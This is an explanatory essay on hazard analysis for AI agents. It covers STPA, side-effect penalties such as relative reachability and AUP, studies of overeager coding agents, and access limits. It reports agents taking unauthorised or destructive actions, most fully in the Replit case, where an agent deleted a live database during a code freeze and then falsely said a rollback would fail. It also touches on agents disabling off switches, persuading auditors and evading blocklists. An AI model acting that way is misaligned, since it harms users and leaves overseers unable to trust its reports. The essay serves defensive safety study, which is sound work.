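System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, starts from the commands that people and programs can give. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, argue that many accidents happen although no component has failed. In one of their examples, a car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The devices and the ferries all worked as their designers intended, but when the cars travelled by ferry, the ferry's movement set off the devices and nobody could drive the cars ashore. The ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

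An STPA has four steps:

1. List the *losses* that the people with a stake in the system want to avoid, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the *control structure*, which shows who or what gives commands to whom, and what information comes back.
3. For each command, or *control action*, ask when it would be unsafe.
4. Ask how each unsafe control action could come about, and how a safe one could go wrong on the way.

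In STPA, a hazard is a state that the system should never be in, such as the earlier example of payment details in the wrong hands. A robot arm moving while a technician is within reach is also a hazard. ISO counts the moving arm itself as a hazard, but it isn't one in STPA, because the cell can't work unless the arm moves.

### An agent that issues refunds

Suppose the castings company also sells cast-iron pans online and has an agent to handle complaints. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, and can either refund the customer's card or send an email. A manager sets the refund policy and can suspend the agent.

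The company decides to prevent three losses:

- L1: The company loses money.
- L2: A customer loses money.
- L3: A customer loses privacy.

Four hazards could lead to them:

- H1: The company has paid a refund that it didn't owe (L1).
- H2: A customer hasn't received a refund that the company owes (L2).
- H3: A customer has false information about a refund (L2).
- H4: Someone has details of another customer's order (L3).

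Leveson and Thomas advise listing at most about seven to ten hazards and leaving out their causes. "The agent misreads a receipt" would not belong on the list, because it is only one of many possible causes of H1. Inverting each hazard gives a safety constraint, such as "the company must not pay a refund that it doesn't owe".

The control structure has two levels. The manager can change the agent's policy or suspend its work, and the agent can issue refunds and send emails. The agent receives information from the order database, the payment system and customers' replies, while the manager receives a weekly report. Both act on what STPA calls a *process model*, which is their beliefs about what they control. The agent's process model might include the belief that a customer has returned a pan.

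In step 3, the analyst asks, for each command, whether a hazard could result if the controller doesn't give it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.

| Command | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent refunds a customer | A cracked pan has come back (H2) | The company owes nothing (H1); the customer has already had the refund (H1); the amount is too high (H1); the amount is too low (H2); the money goes to another customer's card (H1, H2) | Before the pan comes back (H1); months after it comes back (H2) | Does not apply |
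| Agent emails a customer | A refund has failed and the customer doesn't know (H3) | The email contains another customer's order (H4); the email promises a refund that the policy doesn't allow (H3) | The email announces a refund before the payment system confirms it (H3) | Does not apply |
| Manager changes the policy | The law gives customers longer to return goods, but the policy doesn't (H2) | The new policy refuses refunds that the law requires (H2) | The change comes a month after the new law (H2) | An extended Christmas deadline stays in force until March (H1) |
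| Manager suspends the agent | The agent is paying fraudulent claims (H1) | The agent is working properly, and unpaid refunds pile up (H2) | The manager acts on Monday, after a weekend of fraudulent claims (H1) | The agent restarts before anyone has fixed the fault (H1) |

Four commands and four types make 16 questions. Two don't apply, because a refund and an email have no duration. The other 14 produce 20 unsafe control actions.

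Every entry needs to state the context that makes the action unsafe. Issuing a refund, for example, is unsafe when the customer has already been refunded, but not in itself, or the company wouldn't have given the agent that power.

Step 4 looks for the causes. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal approach, partly so that reviewers can check for gaps. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, summarise the approach as four questions. Applied to a customer who gets the same refund twice, they might produce these answers:

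- *How could the controller do this with correct information?* The agent can see the first refund, but its instructions tell it to refund anyone who complains again.
- *How could missing or incorrect information lead to it?* The payment system returned an error although the money had moved, so the agent tries again.
- *How could a correct command go wrong on the way?* The agent asks for one refund, but the software that passes on the request sends it twice.
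- *How could the system respond badly to a command that arrived correctly?* The payment system pays the refund once, but the customer's bank has already reversed the original charge.

A program could prevent the first three by refusing any refund that would bring the total refunded above the price of the order. To prevent the fourth, it would also have to know about the bank's reversal. The last step is useful because somebody who stopped at "the agent refunds the customer twice" would probably have changed only the agent's instructions.

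Asking four questions about each of the 20 unsafe control actions adds 80 questions, which brings the total to 96 once the losses, hazards and control structure are in place. A small company can manage that many.

### Agents inside AI companies

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Simon Mylius applied STPA to a more powerful agent, one that runs experiments inside an AI company and might leak the company's code. He listed six losses and 18 hazards, and numbered the control actions up to at least 24. He then traced four unsafe control actions to their causes. In one scenario, the team responsible for stopping the agent detects a leak but delays because the company wants the research finished. In another, the agent persuades a human auditor that a suspicious piece of work is harmless.

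Mylius compared his results with an existing sketch of a safety case for the same agent. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. He found causes that the sketch had not made explicit. This is a modest success because the sketch was never meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. He also cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. John Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook with Nancy Leveson, also co-wrote Google's account of the trial.

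Carlucci and colleagues studied a coding agent at an imaginary AI company, which they based on real companies' public documents. They wanted to know how people could lose the ability to restrict, check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. The controllers in their control structure are a safety team, a software engineer and the agent. The engineer can, for example, change the agent's permissions, and the safety team can shut the agent down. They listed six losses, eight hazards, seven control actions and 22 unsafe control actions.

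One of the 22 is that the safety team shuts the agent down only after it has produced something harmful. The team might have noticed the problem at once but needed several people's approval, or the warning might have been stuck in a queue. Neither delay involves a broken component, so an analyst who looked only for failed parts would probably miss both.

A language model generated about 250 scenarios for the 22 unsafe control actions, roughly 11 each. Carlucci and colleagues found these far too detailed to use, so they had another instance of the model group them into 35 general ones. In one of these, a controller assumes that a problem is another controller's job. They advise treating the results as candidates rather than a complete list. The method limits the number of questions, but each can have any number of answers, and people have to decide which answers count as the same.

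They also used two other methods, STECA and FRAM. With STECA, they checked whether published safety policies assign every responsibility to someone. The policies named an executive who could approve early internal use of a new model, but nobody with the power to pause or restrict it. With FRAM, they looked at how ordinary variations in people's work can add up and weaken safeguards without anybody giving an unsafe command. They suggest that a company might upgrade its model while its monitors remain tuned to the old one, or that reviewers might read the agent's explanation alongside its code and simply confirm it.

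Leveson and Thomas make a stronger claim for STPA, that in every comparison with older methods, including HAZOP, it found all the causes those methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. They refer readers to presentations at STPA workshops for some of the evidence, and they have an obvious interest in the method. The results for the coding agent don't contradict the claim, because STECA and FRAM were not among the older methods they name, but the results do suggest that an analyst who uses STPA alone will miss things.

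### Four types, unlimited contexts

Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action "provably complete", and the logic is hard to fault. A controller either gives a command or doesn't. Not giving one can be unsafe, and a command it does give can be unsafe only because it is wrong for the situation, comes at the wrong moment, or lasts for the wrong length of time.

But one of the four types, "given", covers much more than the others. Leveson and Thomas divide it into commands that are wrong in the context whatever their size, commands that are too large or too small, and commands in the wrong direction. This works well for their main example, an aircraft's automatic brakes, which can come on during take-off, press too lightly on landing, or pull the aircraft to one side. An email has no size or direction by which to identify what is wrong with it. For an agent that writes freely,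 "given" includes a leaked address, a false promise, MJ Rathbun's article about Scott Shambaugh and a dangerous plan for coming off medication. The type is closed, but a designer can learn very little from it about what to look for.

The contexts raise a similar problem. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, a set of slides, shows how to construct them for an operator who opens train doors. The train is either moving or stopped, and either at a platform or not aligned with one. These two facts give four contexts, and an analyst can decide whether opening the doors would be dangerous in each. Ten yes-or-no facts would give 1,024 contexts, which a computer could still work through, but thirty would give more than a billion.

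An agent with access to a *shell*, a program that accepts typed commands and can start any other program on the computer, faces far more contexts than that. A command's effect may depend on any file on the machine or any service the machine can reach. The agent can also write a new program and run it, so nobody can list the possible commands beforehand.

Carlucci and colleagues treat "execute shell commands" as a single control action with two unsafe versions. The agent may fail to run a command that its task requires, or it may run one that goes beyond the task. The second version covers a script that deletes a year of orders, but a designer still has to work out which commands go beyond the task. They identified no unsafe versions involving wrong timing or duration, although deleting old orders may be harmless after a backup and disastrous before one, and a runaway program can use up computing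 time all weekend. They deliberately kept the analysis at a high level. A more detailed one could split the shell into smaller actions, such as deleting files and installing software, but there is no natural point at which to stop splitting.

### Who supplies the losses?

An analyst has to choose which losses count before asking any of STPA's questions, and the choice greatly affects the results. If the pan shop counted only its own money as a loss, only H1 and nine of the 20 unsafe control actions would remain. All four entries for emails would disappear, so the agent's emails would look harmless.

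The same choice decides whether STPA could have saved the machine shop that closed after the agent's credit report. If the castings company counted its debtors' losses as well as its own, the analyst would ask when an accurate report could cause serious harm, and might think of a debtor who is waiting for a large payment. Otherwise, the analyst would have no reason to ask. Leveson and Thomas let the analysis include any loss that a stakeholder finds unacceptable, but somebody has to decide who the stakeholders are.

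Choosing a broad set of losses also causes problems. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used a language model to help apply a modified STPA to an app that recommends hiking trails. They included indirect stakeholders, such as local businesses, and arrived at 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. They then used the model to help merge similar hazards, which left 50. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than $2. They say they would not otherwise have foreseen some of the hazards, such as recommending a trail in an ecologically sensitive area. But the losses also included "lack of personalization", which most people would consider far less serious than a hiker's death.

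By contrast, all six losses that Carlucci and colleagues list are losses to the AI company, such as lost revenue, reputation or control over its own code. They leave deaths and other harm to society for a separate, higher-level analysis, because mixing the two would blur the boundary of the system. That keeps the analysis manageable, but harm to people outside the company is covered only if somebody does the separate analysis.

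The control structure also depends on the analyst. Mylius's analysis and that of Carlucci and colleagues both cover agents inside AI companies and list six losses each, but one has 18 hazards and the other eight. They differ partly because Mylius concentrated on leaks and included several monitoring systems, and partly because the analysts divided hazards at different levels of detail. Mylius lists sending sensitive data outside the company and hiding it in harmless-looking output as separate hazards, but another analyst might treat the second as a way of doing the first. Carlucci and colleagues say that different analysts would probably produce different control structures and hazards from the same documents.

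For some systems, it is unclear what the control structure should look like. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides prompts that help analysts find the causes of lost control over AI. It covers only a simple kind of control system and leaves for later work systems with several agents, systems with no single controller, and systems with AI that modifies its own training. The pan shop could face the first two cases quite soon. If a customer's agent argues with the shop's agent about a refund, neither the customer nor the shop controls both agents.

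STPA's completeness is therefore of the kind that Taylor found in HAZOP at Grindsted: it holds within the analyst's model of the system.

### Rules for a calendar agent

Defenders of the method can reply that the agent's tools are the problem. A shell is hard to analyse because it can do almost anything, so a company should give its agent a few narrow tools instead. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*. They think general-purpose agents are hard to secure because nobody can state precise safety requirements for such a wide range of work.

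Their example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes. Its three tools list events, change an event and send an email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease for the same time as a meeting with a colleague, Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent's email to Bob reveals the reason. No attacker is involved, and each tool works correctly.

Doshi and colleagues adapted STPA to find out what such an agent must and must not do. They listed the people affected, what those people value, and how the agent's behaviour could cost them it. From this they derived two requirements, which they then turned into rules precise enough for a program to apply:

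- The details of an event are private from anyone not attending it, and so is anything derived from them. An email must not contain information that is private from its recipient.
- After each change to an event, the agent must immediately send one email to every person attending.

A program outside the agent would check every tool call before it takes effect. It could block a forbidden flow of information, require a particular action, allow a safe one, or ask the user about a doubtful one. It needs labels on the data and tools, such as "private" for the medical appointment and "can write to outsiders" for the email tool. With these labels, the program only has to check whether the information in an email came from an event that Bob isn't attending, rather than judge from the wording whether the email reveals something sensitive.

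Doshi and colleagues tested the idea in Alloy, a language for describing a system in logic. Alloy's analyser can search every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. It quickly found sequences in which private data leaked without the rules, but found none once the rules were added. The agent could still reschedule an event and notify people under the rules. For sequences up to the set length, this is stronger evidence than any number of successful trials, because the search checks every possible sequence.

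However, the guarantee applies to a model of the system, and Doshi and colleagues have not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a working agent. The guarantee also depends on correct labels, which are hard to ensure when a tool comes from an unknown supplier. And it covers only the requirements that somebody wrote down. Doshi and colleagues mention that the agent could delete an important event or move a high-priority meeting, but it could do either while following both rules.

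### What narrow tools cost

The pan shop could use the same approach by replacing the agent's free-form emails with five templates, such as "we have paid your refund" and "please send back the pan". The agent would choose a template, and a program would fill in the name, amount and address from a single order. If an order can be in six states, there are 30 combinations of template and state, and the manager could mark each as allowed or forbidden in an afternoon. "We have paid your refund" would be allowed only after the payment system had confirmed the payment. The agent could no longer put one customer's order details in another's email, or make a promise that isn't in the templates.

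The agent would also become much less useful. A customer who asked whether a hairline crack makes a pan unsafe to use would get a template that doesn't answer the question, or have to wait for a member of staff. Doshi and colleagues say they are willing to give up some of an agent's autonomy and usefulness in return for guarantees, and they think that some high-stakes work shouldn't go to agents at all.

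Restricting tools makes coding agents lose more of their usefulness, because the shell can run almost any command, which makes it both valuable to programmers and hard to analyse. A company could replace the shell with three tools, for running the tests, formatting a file and proposing a change. An agent with those tools could correct a misspelt error message, but it would struggle to find out why a server crashes every Tuesday night.

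## Measuring side effects instead of naming hazards

Some AI researchers have proposed penalising an agent for changing the world more than its task requires, instead of narrowing its tools. Designers would then not have to list everything that needs protection, such as order databases and customers' addresses. If they could measure an agent's impact, that single measure might do for digital agents what energy does for robots.

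### The vase in the way

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) sets out the idea for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Suppose a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, with a vase in its path. The robot will probably knock the vase over, because doing so doesn't reduce its reward. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot might still short out a socket or damage a wall.

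A general penalty on change would cover all of these hazards. Amodei and colleagues thought it could work because side effects are similar across tasks. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both leave the furniture standing. People have also arranged their surroundings roughly as they like them, so a random change is more likely to do harm than good.

"Change" is hard to define. Depending on how the designer describes a room, a spinning fan either stays the same or changes constantly. Measuring the agent's control over the world doesn't solve the problem, because a button that cuts off power to a million homes gives the agent a yes-or-no choice, which information theory counts as only one bit of control.

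Most later proposals have the same form:

**total reward = r − β · d(s; s′)**

Here r is the task reward, s is the state of the world after the agent acts, and s′ is the *baseline* state it is compared with. d measures how far apart the two states are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) contrasts the vase with an omelette. With a suitable β, the agent walks round the vase because the detour reduces its reward only slightly, but it still breaks eggs because there is no other way to make an omelette.

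### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues measure impact by what the agent can no longer bring about. They define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

**R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᴺ that any course of action can achieve**

where N is the number of steps from x to y and γ is a discount factor, at most 1, that makes distant states count for less. If the agent can never get to y, R is 0. *Relative reachability* is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline:

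**d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)**

The sum runs over every possible state y, and |S| is the number of states. Taking the maximum with 0 ensures that only losses count.

A grid of six squares is small enough to work through by hand:

| A (start) | Vase | B (goal) |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Empty | Empty |

The agent moves one square at a time, but not diagonally. Each move subtracts a point, and reaching B adds ten. The straight route takes two moves and permanently breaks the vase, while the detour along the bottom row takes four. Without a penalty for side effects, the straight route scores higher, 8 points to 6.

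A state consists of the agent's position and the condition of the vase. The agent can stand on five squares while the vase is whole and six once it is broken, so there are 11 states. At the start, the agent can reach all of them. After it breaks the vase, it can't reach the five in which the vase is whole. If γ is 1 and the baseline is the agent waiting where it is, the penalty for breaking the vase is 5/11, or about 0.45, and the penalty for the detour is zero. The detour scores higher if β is more than 4.4.

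A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can still restore the baseline, would give the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability distinguishes them, but not very well. In a room full of vases, breaking the first rules out roughly half of all states, breaking the second rules out half of the rest, and so on, so the tenth adds only about a thousandth to the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value them, which could help.

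### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced states with goals. The designer gives the agent a set of *auxiliary* goals that it doesn't have to pursue, and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them. This method is called attainable utility preservation (AUP):

**Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|**

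**R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)**

In state s, the agent can take action a or do nothing, written ∅. Qᵢ is the most reward, discounted for delay, that the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i by taking a given action and then pursuing only that goal. R is the task reward and λ is the weight of the penalty. Scale(s) is the sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅) over all auxiliary goals, and dividing by it removes the effect of the goals' arbitrary units.

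Suppose the six-square grid has two auxiliary goals, keeping the vase whole and standing on A, each worth one point per time step. With a discount of 0.9 per step, a goal that the agent can satisfy forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10 points. If the agent waits at A, each goal is worth 10. If it steps onto the vase, the vase goal falls to 1, because the agent earns only the current step's point, and the A goal falls to 9.1, because the agent misses one step at A. The total change is 9.9, and dividing it by the scale of 20 gives a penalty of about 0.5. Stepping down to the bottom row lowers only the A goal, by 0.9, so the penalty is 0.9/20, or 0.045.

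| | Through the vase | Around it |
|---|---|---|
| Points without a penalty | 8 | 6 |
| Relative reachability penalty | 0.45 | 0 |
| Points with β = 10 | 3.5 | 6 |
| AUP penalty, whole route | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Points with λ = 10 | 2.1 | 4.2 |

One of these auxiliary goals mentions the vase, but the method doesn't require naming the hazard. Turner and colleagues found that random goals worked too, and that five were enough. Their explanation is that very different goals often depend on the same things. Damage to a factory machine, for instance, interferes with every product the machine could make.

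AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it.

### From small grids to SafeLife

Krakovna and colleagues tested the measures in grids not much bigger than this one. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push it into a corner, where it can no longer be moved, or take a slightly longer route that leaves the box movable. Agents with no penalty pushed it into the corner, while agents with relative reachability or AUP took the longer route.

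For each penalty and grid, however, the researchers tried eight values of β and kept the one that scored best on a performance measure that included the side effect. The results show that a suitable β exists, but a designer who doesn't know the side effects in advance can't find it this way.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five grids, including one where the agent could bump into a person and one where it could disable its off switch. AUP passed all five tests when the agent had a perfect model of the grid and planned nine steps ahead. A version without a model failed the off-switch test.

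*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) describes a harder test, based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red ones. It earns nothing for nearby green patterns, which are fragile enough that a small disturbance can spread. To measure side effects, the researchers compare the green cells with those in a run where the agent did nothing, and calculate how much of the pattern would have to move, and how far, to turn one arrangement into the other.

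Agents trained only to score points did a lot of damage. A simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state helped somewhat in static environments. Where some cells produced new life at random, the penalty outweighed the reward and encouraged agents to destroy those cells.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried AUP on four SafeLife tasks. They used a single auxiliary goal, made by training a neural network to compress the agent's view of the grid into one number. The table compares AUP with the same learning method without a penalty.

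| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Build patterns, many green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns, with random new life | 111% | 39% |
| Remove patterns | Similar | About 75% |

This was an advance on the small grids, since SafeLife has billions of states and the penalty did not refer to green cells. But the agents still caused damage, and the main tests used the training levels. When the researchers raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving.

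### Compared with what?

The results depend heavily on the baseline. The *starting state* is the easiest to use, but it attributes every later change to the agent. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' grids, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. Agents with this baseline and either relative reachability or AUP took the sushi off the belt, because the person eating it would count as a change from the starting state. An office agent with the same baseline might block new orders while tidying the order database.

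The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent doesn't interfere. But this baseline can give an agent an incentive to undo its own good work. Suppose the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt. The intact vase then counts as a deviation, because it would otherwise have broken. After collecting the reward, the agent can remove the deviation by putting the vase back on the belt. Similarly, the pan shop's agent could refund a customer and then cancel the refund.

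Turner and colleagues' answer was the *stepwise inaction* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, as in the six-square grid. The agent receives one penalty for moving the vase and has no reason to put it back. To include delayed effects, it has to simulate what would happen after acting and after doing nothing.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) object in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that this also removes the incentive to clean up. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless somebody closes it. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. They suggest using a causal model to separate the results of a completed task, which the agent should leave alone, from by-products that it should clean up. This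 is harder for tasks with no clear end.

Doing nothing isn't always safe, either. If a driver stops steering on a winding road, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent driving that car would not be penalized for spilling coffee in it if the penalty compares the result with what would have happened had the agent done nothing. An agent that runs a payroll has a similar problem, because employees don't get paid if it does nothing.

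### Changes that people want

Many useful actions are irreversible. If a former customer asks the castings company to erase his data, the agent should make sure that nobody can recover it. Relative reachability penalises this just as it would an accidental deletion. A large enough task reward can outweigh the penalty, as with the omelette, but the same penalty weight must also be high enough to prevent accidents.

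Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for each kilogram of waste. The controller may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Changing the penalty's weight doesn't help, because a high weight shuts the plant down and a low one lets the toxic waste out. A designer who starts with a high weight and lowers it in steps may also jump from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage.

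Penalising only bad changes would require somebody to say which changes are bad, which the measure was meant to avoid. Turner and colleagues have a partial solution. An agent that had already learned to handle vases, clean floors and run machines could use those tasks as auxiliary goals. It would then be penalised for anything that interfered with them, including accidents nobody had foreseen. A list of goals could therefore be much shorter than a list of hazards, though it would protect only what those goals depend on.

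### Side effects of language-model agents

Nobody can list every state of an office's computers, so recent studies of language-model agents mostly measure whether an agent made changes its user hadn't authorised. This kind of measurement is new. A July 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, found only one paper on unrequested actions by coding agents, though several more have appeared since.

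*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a definition for office work:

**collateral damage = W \ (A_explicit ∪ A_implicit)**

W is the set of changes the agent made, A_explicit contains those the user authorised, and A_implicit contains minor bookkeeping. The backslash removes the authorised changes from W. This avoids several problems with baselines, because the change the user asked for never counts as damage. However, somebody has to write down the authorised changes for every task.

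The researchers measured side effects in 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, using 11 models. Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous, such as a request to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when there were two with that subject. The measure records whether a change is visible outside the company, but not how severe it is or whether it hurts anyone.

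*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the one paper in the survey that measures side effects. It ran four coding products through 500 scenarios. In one, the user asks for a tidy-up of a folder that contains the only copy of some passwords, and three of the four products deleted that copy. The paper also counts unauthorised reading of sensitive files as overstepping, although it changes nothing on the disk. Claude Code overstepped in none of the paired scenarios when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to do, and in 17.1% when the researchers removed that statement.

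Some studies try to measure the size of the damage. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026), one model continued real coding sessions with another, and a third scored how far the agent had exceeded its instructions and how serious the result was. On a scale from 1 to 10, the three tested models averaged between 1.4 and 1.5. These scores are one model's estimates, made after the session has ended, so they can't be used to stop an action. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the AUP penalty to language-model agents, replacing auxiliary goals with scores from other models or simple checks.

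Reversibility looks like a promising measure for files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 207 reports of agents damaging or leaking files and finds that 29% required substantial effort to fix. A program can check whether a backup exists before an agent deletes a file, but it can't make a leaked password secret again.

### One email, many minds

The side effects of messages are the hardest to measure because a message changes few files but may change what many people know or believe. In one example from *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a user asks an agent to prepare a reminder for students who haven't paid their tuition and to include supporting documents. The agent produces a mass email with every student's payment status attached, which on the user's computer is only one message with one attachment.

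The office agent's spreadsheet of unpaid bills shows how the measures fail. If the agent sends it to the false auditor instead of the accountant, the company's files differ by only one address. Relative reachability treats the two emails alike if it counts only what the recipient knows, because neither recipient can unlearn what the file says. AUP measures what the agent itself can still achieve. The agent can send emails and pay invoices as well after the fraud as before, so the penalty doesn't reflect the customers' €38,000 loss unless an auxiliary goal involves their bank accounts. A list of authorised recipients would catch this email, but not the credit report that closed the machine shop, because the company had authorised that report.

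Telling the emails apart by their effects would again mean predicting how each recipient will respond. The early experiments avoided this problem because the people in their small grids only ate sushi or paced up and down. Wainwright and Eckersley wrote that a full account of an agent's effects would need theories of causality and moral responsibility, including for interactions with other agents, and they left these theories out.

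Even with an excellent model of people, a problem would remain, because almost any email changes somebody's afternoon, and small changes can spread. Lindner and colleagues point out that where small disturbances grow, every action appears to have a large impact, so changing the weight of the penalty helps no more than it does at the chemical plant. A coarser description of the world would help, such as one that tracks customers' total debts instead of each person's day, but one customer's ruin might not show up in the total.

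Persuading a customer means changing his beliefs, so a penalty on changing them would discourage an agent from telling him the true delivery times as well as from inventing a rival buyer.

Lindner and colleagues suggest a way around some of these difficulties. A measure could compare the probability of each outcome with and without the action, averaging over all other influences, instead of comparing two exact futures. An ordinary email would change the details of the recipient's day but hardly affect his chance of going bankrupt. They knew of no working version in 2021, and one would still need a model of how people respond. A language model could probably guess fairly well in obvious cases, such as an unknown "auditor" asking for a list of debts, but this would be a judgement about a particular reader rather than a measurement of the email.

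They also suggest treating a high impact score as a reason to ask a person instead of as a penalty. The score could then be quite rough, since a false alarm would only lead to an unnecessary question. *Task Success Is Not Enough* provides some evidence on the downside of asking, though it didn't use an impact score to decide when to ask. On 115 of its tasks, a policy of confirming first reduced unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% for three models, but their task completion rates fell by 13 to 17 percentage points.

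## Limiting what the agent can reach

With a hazard list or an impact measure, the agent can attempt anything, and a person or program has to judge each attempt. A company can instead decide beforehand what the agent can access and change. If the order database rejects delete commands from the office agent's account, nobody has to foresee what might lead the agent to delete a year of orders.

### Use, space and time

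Robot engineers make this kind of decision in the first step of ISO's method, when they set a machine's limits of use, space and time. All three limits have counterparts for digital agents.

| Limit | Casting cell | Office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Loading rough castings into the grinding machine | Paying suppliers' invoices and reminding customers of unpaid bills |
| Space | The area inside the fence | The systems the agent can connect to, and the accounts and passwords it has for them |
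| Time | The arm's working life and the intervals between services | The length of a session, or the amount the agent may spend on computing before it stops |

Limits of use are the hardest to enforce on an agent. A robot arm bolted to the floor and fitted with a gripper can do little except move castings, but an agent that can email a payment reminder can email anything else too. Companies therefore enforce limits of use largely through limits of space, by withholding whatever the permitted tasks don't require. For example, an agent that chases late payments needs access to the invoices but not the payroll password.

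Time limits also work differently for agents. An arm's time limits concern wear, such as when a joint might fail, while a limit on an agent's session restricts how much it can do before somebody looks at the results. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, stopped each run of a coding agent after 600 seconds or $5 of spending. Such a limit would stop an agent from sending messages all weekend, but it would do little about a delete command, which takes less than a second.

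### Allowed lists and blocked lists

A company can write these limits as a list of allowed actions, so that the system refuses everything else, or as a list of blocked actions, so that it permits everything else.

Listing what an agent may do sometimes has the same effect as listing what it may not do. If a database offers exactly four operations (read, add, change and delete), blocking the last two is the same as allowing only the first two. But an agent with a shell can run an unlimited number of commands. If the company allows only ten, the agent is limited to those, but if it blocks ten, the agent can still run all the others, including ones nobody at the company has heard of.

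Mistakes in the two lists are also discovered differently. If the castings company forgets to allow a new supplier's website, the agent reports that it can't log in, and somebody adds the site that afternoon. If the company forgets to block deletion of the order archive, it may not find out until the agent has deleted it.

The computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder recommended allowed lists in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Their rule was to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". Blocked lists have done badly with AI agents. *One Goal, Many Commands* (2026) reports that between 69.0% and 98.6% of blocked-command lists are fragile, because an agent can often do the same thing with a different command.

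Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run with a fairly strict list of allowed actions. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a "dontAsk" setting, in which the software refuses any action that would normally need the user's approval, unless the user has allowed it in advance.

An allowed list gives little protection if one of its entries is very broad. An agent allowed to run the Python interpreter, for example, can run any program written in Python. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own rule allowing some shell commands. It also reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed an interpreter, which is nearly as broad.

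Even a strict allowed list covers every action the agent can take, but not the harms those actions can cause. If an agent may do only five things, and one is "email a customer about an unpaid bill", the designer still can't tell from the list which of those emails will hurt somebody.

### The Replit database

Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days in July 2025 building an app with an AI agent from the software company Replit. He described what he wanted, and the agent wrote the code. The agent then deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 of companies, according to SaaStr. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page dates the deletion to 18 July.

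Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change anything, and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. The agent ran database queries that returned no results, then issued the destructive commands. When Lemkin questioned it, it said it had panicked (Fortune, 2025), but a model's description of its own motives is weak evidence of what went wrong.

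The agent's access is better established. The app had a single database for both testing and real use, and the agent could change it directly. Lemkin had assumed there were two.

The agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier state, wouldn't work. He tried one anyway and got the records back. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation already stated that a rollback reverses database changes. SaaStr adds that the agent couldn't look up Replit's internal documentation on rollbacks, which may explain its false answer.

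Lemkin's freeze was a limit of use, but he set it only by telling the agent, and Replit had no means of enforcing it. There was no limit of space. If the agent had worked on a separate test database, without the password for the live one, the same commands would have emptied only the test copy. This protection would have worked regardless of why the agent ignored the freeze, which nobody has established.

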